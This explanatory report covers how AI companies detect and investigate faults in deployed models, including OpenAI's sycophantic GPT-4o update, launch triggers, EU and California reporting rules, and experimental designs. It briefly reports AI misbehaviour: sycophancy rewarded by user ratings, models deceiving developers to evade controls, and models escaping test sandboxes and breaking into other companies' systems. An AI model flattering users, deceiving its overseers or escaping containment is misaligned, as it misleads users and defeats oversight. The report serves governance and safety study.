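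The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in ChatGPT.

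Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

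Before launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

- **Offline tests** of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness gave mostly good results.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but they dealt mainly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no launch test for sycophancy.
- **An A/B test** gave the new model to a small share of users, who seemed to like it.
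- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy.

Despite vague doubts about the update, OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ones. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in both training and the test, so the test was a poor check on whether training on those ratings had made the model worse. The testers' impressions came from a different source, so they were more independent evidence.

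The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours and was complete before OpenAI had worked out the cause.

OpenAI then changed its launch rule. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, relying on indirect measures or expert impressions if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, try some updates first with volunteers who would give direct feedback, and announce even subtle changes.

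### Would another trigger have worked?

A test for sycophancy would have been the most direct trigger. OpenAI could have given the old and new models the same set of mistaken opinions and bad plans, and held the update if the new model endorsed clearly more of them. OpenAI recognised the change within days of launch, so the test would probably have detected it. A false alarm would have delayed the update by a few days while someone read the answers. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it had reason to build such a test, but a company can't do this for problems it hasn't thought of.

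Expert doubts can catch problems that nobody has named, and the number of false alarms depends on how many experts must object to stop a launch. Suppose ten testers try each update, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound update and a 40% chance of objecting to a faulty one.

| Hold the update if | Faulty updates held | Sound updates held |
|---|---|---|
| At least one tester objects | 99% | 65% |
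| At least three testers object | 83% | 7% |

If one update in 20 is faulty, the first rule would needlessly delay about 12 of the 19 sound ones, and the second would delay only one or two. The second rule would also miss one faulty update in six. The testers would have to write down their verdicts before discussing them, because one confident tester with a doubt could persuade two others to share it.

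OpenAI has not said how many testers had doubts in April 2025, or how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, and its rule can't be judged without those figures. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which is too few to estimate either rate accurately. The doubts look decisive in hindsight partly because companies rarely write about launches that worried testers and then went fine.

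A hold on a release doesn't have to last until everyone agrees. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for their worst examples, looked for what those had in common, and written a short test for it. A smaller first release would have helped less unless OpenAI also changed what it measured, because the A/B test was already a small release and its results were favourable.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many false alarms tend to answer alarms slowly or stop answering them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The European Medicines Agency's addendum points out that very low thresholds can produce more signals than assessors can handle, which takes time away from the real ones, while very high thresholds delay or prevent the discovery of side effects.

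The decision rule makes this harder, because a well-chosen trigger can still be wrong most of the time. In the example with the $40,000 inquiry, an inquiry is worth opening at a 24% probability of a fault, so about three in four will find nothing wrong. Managers who see only that record may conclude that the trigger is too sensitive and raise the threshold, even though finding the real faults saves more than the unsuccessful inquiries cost. They would do better to compare the harm avoided over a year with the total cost of the inquiries.

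The addendum proposes measuring a detection system by the share of real problems it finds, the share of its signals that are real, and how long it takes to detect a problem. It recommends measuring these on the database where the system will run, and again as the data change. It also notes that the share of signals that are real falls the longer a drug has been on the market, so thresholds might vary with a product's age. An AI company could likewise use more sensitive triggers for the first few days after a release and less sensitive ones later.

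### The pull towards easy measurements

Written triggers tend to rely on numbers that a company already collects. The NIST workshop participants worried about this streetlight effect, and it affected the cases above. OpenAI had ratings but no measure of sycophancy. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

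News coverage also influences which problems get attention. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that current monitoring focuses on incidents, which depend heavily on what the press reports. A harm that affects many people slightly, or affects people with little access to journalists, may never be counted as an incident.

To counter this, companies can let any employee request a preliminary check based on a few transcripts, without a supporting metric. They can also have investigators spend some of their time reading randomly chosen conversations. Each time they find a fault, they can work back through the records to find its earliest sign and check whether any existing trigger would have caught that sign.

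Checking the measurement first can become a way to avoid investigating. Almost any bad result could have an innocent explanation, such as a stricter grader or an unusual week, and a busy team may accept the first one that sounds plausible. If the company records every signal it dismisses and why, someone outside the team can reopen a random few each month and find out how many reflected real problems.

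## Rules that set triggers in advance

A company that writes its own triggers can relax them when an inquiry would be inconvenient. Laws, codes of practice and published company policies limit that freedom by stating beforehand when a company has to look again. They rely on four kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Reassess the model every six months | A fault can last for months before the next review |
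| Change to the system | Reassess before releasing a retrained version | Behaviour can get worse with no change to the system, as in concept drift |
| Measured threshold | Reassess if the error rate passes 17% | It covers only what someone measures |
| Incident | Investigate after a death | The harm has already happened |

If a fault is equally likely to start at any time, a review every six months finds it after three months on average. Most rules therefore combine fixed review dates with at least one other trigger.

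### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Articles 72 and 73 cover monitoring and serious incidents for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Act's first substantive amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Articles 72 and 73 should therefore have little practical effect until those dates.

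The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale.

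Those providers can follow a voluntary code to help show that they comply. Its safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code and Meta has not. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In some of them, it asked how companies monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

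California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

### Dates

Under the Code, a company must send the AI Office an updated safety report on its most capable models at least every six months, based on a full risk assessment. It can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the current model counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if the current model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report. A company with poor monitoring could miss a change and wrongly claim the last exemption in good faith.

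SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage catastrophic risk, at least once a year. Every three months, or on another schedule they choose, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Neither requirement obliges a company to retest a model it has already released.

### Changes to the system

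The Code requires a new safety report when a company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. Another example is a material change in how people use the model, so some kinds of input drift could count. If the company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the full assessment before releasing the change.

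SB 53 requires a public report when a company releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The company's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial, so two developers could make the same update and disagree about whether it requires a report.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs fresh permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for a model that its maker retrains every few months, so since December 2022 federal law has allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which under FDA guidance has three parts:

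1. **Planned changes.** The manufacturer lists the specific modifications it expects to make.
2. **Protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and states the scores that the new version must reach.
3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how it will control the risks.

Suppose a plan for a sepsis model allows retraining on new hospital data, as long as the new version still catches at least 90% of cases in every age group. The manufacturer can release a version that meets this requirement without asking the FDA again. It can't use the plan to release a version that catches 93% of cases overall but only 87% among patients over 80. Adding a prediction of heart failure would fall outside the plan and might need a new application.

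A plan approved before the results are in is a better test than one written afterward, because the manufacturer can't adjust the pass mark to fit the results. But the plan covers changes the manufacturer intends to make, not drift. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how to monitor AI devices in use and what should trigger a response.

### Measured thresholds in company frameworks

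The Code and SB 53 let companies set most of the numbers. The Code requires each company to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also requires quick tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that the company chooses and justifies. The trigger points might depend on elapsed time, computing power or how many people have access.

The companies' choices appear in their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares several, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. Those 2025 versions answered the main questions as follows:

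| | What prompts a new assessment | Who decides | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model equivalent to one trained with four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Summaries of its capability and safeguards reports |
| OpenAI | A major change in how it offers a model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Test results and its reasons for major releases |
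| Google DeepMind | A version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Internal governance bodies | Model reports; it also aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

Anthropic's triggers were the most specific. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment before either limit was reached. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which relies more on dates and commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

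All three frameworks are mainly about models becoming more dangerous, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A fall in quality doesn't trigger them. Neither the drop in the assistant's satisfaction rate nor the coding faults that Claude's users complained about in 2026 would come near any of these thresholds. OpenAI's promise to block launches over personality problems covers some of this gap, but it applies before release.

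The frameworks also leave the final decision with people who run the business. The Code deals with this by giving two jobs to different executives. Those in charge of research or products manage the risk, including the response to serious incidents. Another, who must not run those activities, monitors how well they do it. A company that adopts this arrangement, along with board-level oversight and internal audit, can presume that it meets the Code's requirement to assign clear responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says this requirement needs clarification more than any other part of the Code's rules on responsibility.

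### Incidents

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that draft guidance lists "significant drops in accuracy" as a possible malfunction. But the drop must lead to one of the listed harms, so a lower satisfaction rate alone would not qualify.

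The Code sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives similar time limits for high-risk systems, but no separate one for cybersecurity. Under both sets of rules, a company must report once a causal link is reasonably likely, rather than wait for proof.

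SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

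In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that, under the definition in California's law, the incident may not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing, and it was debatable whether the break-in showed a higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

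Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that the incident was reportable in the EU, though future ones may not be. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI informed the European Commission before disclosing the incident publicly, as did Anthropic after its models broke into three companies' systems during tests.

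### Whether a company must find the cause

After an incident, most reporting rules require at least a provisional answer to whether the AI system caused the harm. They differ much more on the follow-up question of why the system behaved that way.

| Rule | What the company must do | Must it find out why the system failed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor performance and check compliance | No |
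| AI Act, Article 73 | Report, investigate, assess the risk and correct | Not expressly |
| Code of Practice | Report, investigate and describe its response | Yes, in a root cause analysis |
| SB 53 | Report | No |
| FDA device rules | Report, investigate and correct where needed | Yes, it must evaluate the cause of each reportable event |
| Company frameworks | Reassess the risk and add safeguards if needed | Generally no |

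California requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. A company could comply fully without knowing what caused the incident, and it may amend the report later but doesn't have to investigate.

Under the Code, the root cause analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The company must also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. None of this has to appear in the first report. The company must add what it learns at least every four weeks and submit the full analysis within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

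That last deadline is loose because the time starts running only when the incident is resolved. OpenAI finished rolling back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before it had worked out the cause. If a rollback counts as resolving an incident, a company in that position would have 60 days from the rollback to explain the cause. If the incident stays open until someone finds the cause, there is no final date. The Code also asks for information only to the best of the company's knowledge, which is sensible because some causes are never found.

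FDA rules require device manufacturers to investigate each reportable death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction and evaluate its cause. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if they need to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. In the EU, manufacturers report health injuries from AI medical devices under the medical device regulations, and Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports under that act for these devices to breaches of fundamental rights.

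Article 73 protects the evidence that a causal inquiry needs. Until a provider has told the authorities, it may not conduct any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who want to remove components one at a time would be safer working on a copy. The article doesn't specify whether the ban covers an emergency rollback, which could destroy the same evidence. Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's preamble that the relevant records may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so it has to start keeping them beforehand.

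A regulator can also ask for explanations later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced and how these had changed their risk assessments and safety practices.

### Fixed thresholds and discretion

With a fixed threshold, staff know in advance when they have to act, and an auditor can check the records against the rule. An engineer who wants to delay a popular product can also point to a number instead of arguing from a hunch.

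Companies can stay under a threshold without reducing the risk. Suppose a rule requires a review whenever a new version scores more than three points below the previous one. Five updates that each lose two points would take the score from 86% to 76% without a single review. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full review would trigger a review at the second update. Anthropic's 2025 policy took this approach, counting improvements from the last full assessment.

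Fixed definitions also fail when nobody foresaw the problem. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company may need to investigate an incident to find out whether it meets California's definition. They ask lawmakers to require short reports of a wide range of unexpected events and to keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. The rule of considering effort when opening an inquiry supports this proposal, because short reports take little work.

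Discretion lets a company act on problems that no one specified in advance. The Code's "reasonable grounds" test would allow a company to reassess a model because experts found its tone disturbing. The same wording also lets a company decide that it does not yet have reasonable grounds, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise. OpenAI had full discretion to hold back the GPT-4o update in April 2025 but released it.

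The Code makes some of that discretion easier to check. When a company releases a model, its safety report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. If one of them later occurs, the company has reason to update the report. For example, if the report says the safety case depends on a filter blocking at least 95% of dangerous requests, a later test showing that the filter blocks only 88% would be hard to dismiss. A company can still write vague conditions, but the AI Office can read them and object before anything goes wrong.

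Any trigger can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Incident deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a problem, so a company that monitors less will face fewer deadlines. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar effect when a company has to report only what its risk assessments find and no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be. The EU rules counter this by making monitoring a duty in itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers of high-risk systems must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. The page doesn't specify how much data is enough. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk rules are due to apply.

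The best arrangement is probably a fixed minimum set of reviews, with discretion to order more. Set dates, major changes and listed incidents would each require a review that no manager could cancel. Named staff outside the product team could order further reviews on weaker evidence if they gave written reasons. Anthropic's 2025 policy was close to this, except that the officer who could order extra assessments also shared the final decision with the chief executive.

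## Experiments that test whether a change caused an effect

The most reliable way to measure a change's effect is an A/B test, in which the company gives the change to some randomly chosen users and not to others over the same period.

### Randomised comparisons

Suppose the company behind the assistant suspects its new system prompt of lowering satisfaction. A randomised comparison takes four steps:

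1. Software assigns each user at random to the old prompt or the new one and keeps the user there. In *PageLLM* (2025), a test of a language-model system on a shopping site's search engine, the engineers assigned by user ID so that nobody would see both versions.
2. Before the test starts, the company picks an outcome, such as whether a user's first conversation passes the grader.
3. Afterwards it subtracts the old prompt's pass rate from the new one's. The difference is the estimated effect.
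4. It calculates how far chance could have moved that estimate. With n users in each group and pass rates p₁ and p₂:

   standard error = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

The company also has to decide how many users it needs. A common choice is to test for an effect in either direction at the 5% level, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Statisticians call that 80% the test's power. The number of users per group is then:

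n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 77%:

n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

Even with 2,900 users per group, the test will miss a three-point fall one time in five. If the measured fall is exactly three points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 points, so the company knows the direction of the change much better than its size. Detecting a one-point fall takes more than 25,000 users per group.

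The formula assumes independent users who each count once. If every user contributes ten conversations with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the company needs about 5,600 conversations per group, from 560 people. Ratings are a worse outcome than grader scores here. If 2% of users leave a rating, collecting 2,900 ratings requires 145,000 users. The new prompt may also change which users leave ratings, so that the raters in the two groups are no longer comparable even though the full groups are.

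Large services have enough traffic to detect small effects. The *PageLLM* test ran for about a week on more than ten million users and detected a 0.14% rise in the click rate. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a smaller test, from 7 April to 8 May 2026, in which a language model reordered the homes shown to half the users. Compared with the old ordering, clicks rose by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%.

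A randomised experiment supports causal conclusions only about the variable it randomised. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the trial did not randomise the amount of use, so people who were already doing badly may have used it more.

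### Slow effects and favourable ratings

A two-week test can't measure effects that appear in the third month. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Tests at the platforms typically last between three days and three months. Most participants thought long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-run ones. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

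The exceptions include changes to content quality, which are similar to the changes an AI company makes when it retrains a model. Facebook removed some quality filters, including the one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their queries, and only gradually came back less often. A company that counted searches in the first week might have concluded that people liked the worse results.

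The effect of a change can also shift as its novelty wears off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal calculations to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and did so faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A one-session test would have measured the appeal at its highest and missed the growing attachment.

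Running a test for longer won't show how a chatbot affects people's social lives if the company measures only whether they liked the answers. In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that people consistently rated a sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than a neutral one (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Yet those who used the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. The difference is small and the team had registered the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs repeating.

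Ratings can also favour a less accurate model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four system prompts. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special prompt and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. About 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated the accuracy-first version the least satisfying and least respectful. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how good the finished emails were, but with about 50 people per version in each study, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

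Real traffic shows a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer. Still, the evidence is consistent enough that a company testing a change in tone should measure accuracy separately from approval, which OpenAI relied on in its A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

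*Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists three weaknesses of long trials: dropout, changes in behaviour among people who know they are being recorded, and follow-up that is still short. If dissatisfied users leave, those who remain may look happier than the original group, so analysts should follow up everyone they assigned.

### Holdouts, staged releases and comparisons over time

A long-term holdout keeps a small random group on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. It can reveal slow effects if the difference between the two groups' versions stays the same, but it often doesn't. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies keep refining the new version, so after a year the holdout measures the combined effect of all those changes. If the tenth update did the damage, comparing the new version with the original can't show that by itself.

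In a staged release, the new version goes to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. This limits the harm from a bad update, and each stage before the last doubles as a randomised comparison if the order is random. It fails if the company starts with volunteers or with one country. It can also fail in the arithmetic. Suppose 10,000 users a week take part, with 10% on the new version in week one and 50% in week two. Both versions satisfy 86% of users in the first week and 78% in the second, when requests happen to be harder. Pooling the two weeks gives:

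new version: (1,000 × 86% + 5,000 × 78%) / 6,000 = 79.3%

old version: (9,000 × 86% + 5,000 × 78%) / 14,000 = 83.1%

The new version looks almost four points worse because most of its users arrived in the bad week. Comparing the versions within each week removes the error.

Sometimes the version one user gets affects another user's outcome. If a new way of routing requests overloads the servers, users on the old version get slow answers too, so the difference between the groups understates the slowdown. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) discusses the same problem in ride-hailing, where a new pricing rule for some drivers changes the behaviour of the rest. The remedy is to treat the whole city as one unit and switch it between versions at random times.

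Switching works only if the effect of each version wears off within a known time. Bojinov and colleagues say that the effect of surge pricing typically fades within an hour or two. If the effect lasts two hours and the company picks a version by coin toss every hour, an hour is usable only when it and the two before it had the same version. This happens a quarter of the time, so about 84 of the 336 hours in two weeks are usable. Switching less often wastes fewer hours but gives fewer independent comparisons. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments*, show that the best schedule also depends on how strongly errors at nearby times are correlated. Even the slowest practical schedule may be too fast if an assistant remembers past conversations or a user stays wary for weeks after one bad answer.

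A rollback is a single switch back to the old version. If satisfaction recovers, the change was probably responsible, as long as nothing else changed at the same time. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began its rollback in April 2025, so no one could tell from the recovery alone how much each step had contributed. Companies also tend to roll back after an unusually bad week, and the following week would probably have been better anyway. The harm can also persist after a rollback, since users who left may not return.

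Difference-in-differences uses a group that the change never reached to estimate the background movement. Suppose the new prompt went only to English-speaking users, whose satisfaction fell from 86% to 78%, while satisfaction among German speakers fell from 84% to 80%:

effect = (78 − 86) − (80 − 84) = −4 points

The groups can start at different levels, but the comparison assumes they would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. If exams in English-speaking countries brought in harder homework questions that June, the exams would account for some of the four points. Similar movement in earlier months makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, the music service, that let researchers check such methods against randomised results. Methods based on ordinary records, including some that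 followed the same listeners over time, were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

Sometimes no comparison group exists. *Who's in Charge?* found that the share of rated conversations with a risk of distortion rose sharply around June 2025, close to the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued for several months, and the people leaving feedback may also have changed. Without a comparable group using the older models, the study could not attribute the rise to any one cause.

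### Replay and ablation

In a replay test, engineers run the same recorded requests through both versions, which avoids the problem of comparing different users. Nobody has to receive a suspect answer, so replay is the natural first test when the suspected fault is dangerous.

The recording has to include everything that reached the model. If engineers replay a question from May but let the assistant search today's web, they change the documents it retrieves as well as the model version.

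Replay works only for the first answer, because the user's later messages were replies to the old version. Suppose the old version asked "Do you mean federal or state tax?" and the user wrote "the second one". If the new version answers without asking, the user's recorded reply makes no sense. Engineers can still give both versions the same conversation history and compare their next answers, but they can't see how the user would have reacted to the new one.

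Some companies fill this gap by using language models to simulate users. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) tried this on an archive of real experiments by the website Upworthy and recovered only 39% of the effect seen in people. Adjusting the simulated answers to match human data removed the shortfall, but that requires having human data. Persson also warns that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulated users would be most useful.

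Ablation removes or reverses one component at a time and measures what changes. The comparison is valid only if the other components keep working as before, which they won't if, say, removing a filter also removes the step that formats text for the model. Engineers can run ablations on replayed requests or with live users, which measure different things. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes a recommendation system at the software company Autodesk. A live test compared the new system, with its language-model features switched off, with the old hand-written rules. A separate offline ablation measured what those features added. Neither test showed how the language-model features affected real users, so the company planned another live test to measure that.

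### Several changes at once

A company that has made three changes since May might test each separately and find nothing wrong, because some faults appear only in combination. Suppose the company rewrote the system prompt, adopted a search tool that returns longer documents, and set the app to drop the oldest messages when a conversation runs out of room. The long documents fill the available space, so the app starts dropping messages the user still needs. A full factorial test tries all eight combinations:

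| System prompt | Search tool | Message trimming | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Off | 86% |
| New | Old | Off | 86% |
| Old | New | Off | 86% |
| Old | Old | On | 86% |
| New | New | Off | 86% |
| New | Old | On | 86% |
| Old | New | On | 78% |
| New | New | On | 78% |

Adding any one change to the old system does no harm. The loss comes from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on another:

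interaction = (both − trimming only) − (search only − neither) = (78 − 86) − (86 − 86) = −8 points

Ablation from the full new system would find this fault, since reversing either the search tool or the trimming restores satisfaction to 86%. Each reversal would appear to recover eight points, but reversing both would not recover sixteen. Ablation fails when either of two changes is enough to cause the whole fall, because reversing one leaves the other in place and doesn't restore satisfaction. Adding each change alone to the old system would expose both.

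A factorial test with eight groups needs relatively few users because every user counts towards the estimate for each change. Half of all users have the new search tool, for example, whatever other changes they have. Detecting an average three-point effect of any one change takes about 5,900 users in total, or 740 per combination. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many. The number of combinations doubles with each extra change, so ten changes would need 1,024.

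Kirk and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a chatbot, varying its relationship-seeking (five strengths), the type of conversation topic (two) and its memory of past chats (on or off), for 20 combinations in total. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot.

### Models that alter the outcomes used to judge them

All these designs need a reliable measure of the outcome. A sepsis model may not have one, because successful treatment makes its correct warnings look like false alarms, and this happens more often when doctors trust the model. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would become ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 cases. Because only 20 patients become ill, the warnings appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 60%.

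A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure whose chance of survival a model estimates at 9%. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. The prediction counts as correct, and retraining on such deaths makes the model predict even lower chances of survival for similar patients.

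*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients while still separating high-risk from low-risk patients well. It also proves that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after doctors start using it, using it has changed nothing. If a hospital sees this match persist, its doctors may therefore not be acting on the model's predictions.

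Checking the model only on untreated patients, a shortcut that Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) describe in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, can mislead because doctors tend to leave untreated the patients who seem least at risk. If doctors instead chose ten of the 100 flagged patients at random to leave untreated, about six would become ill. Each of the ten had a 10% chance of selection and so counts as ten patients, which gives the correct figure of 60. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

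*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a doctor decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. Each procedure checks one of three things, with follow-up either randomised or left to doctors as usual.

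Estimating a treatment's effect from patient records depends on two assumptions. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each option. Conditional exchangeability means that the records contain everything that influences both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome.

| What the hospital checks | Assumptions with randomised follow-up | Assumptions with doctors' own decisions |
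|---|---|---|
| Average share of predictions that prove correct | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability |
| The same share within chosen groups of patients | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | None | Conditional exchangeability |

When doctors make their own decisions, the first two checks also need a preliminary study of how doctors choose. Positivity is hardest to satisfy when the model is accurate, because doctors then almost always follow it.

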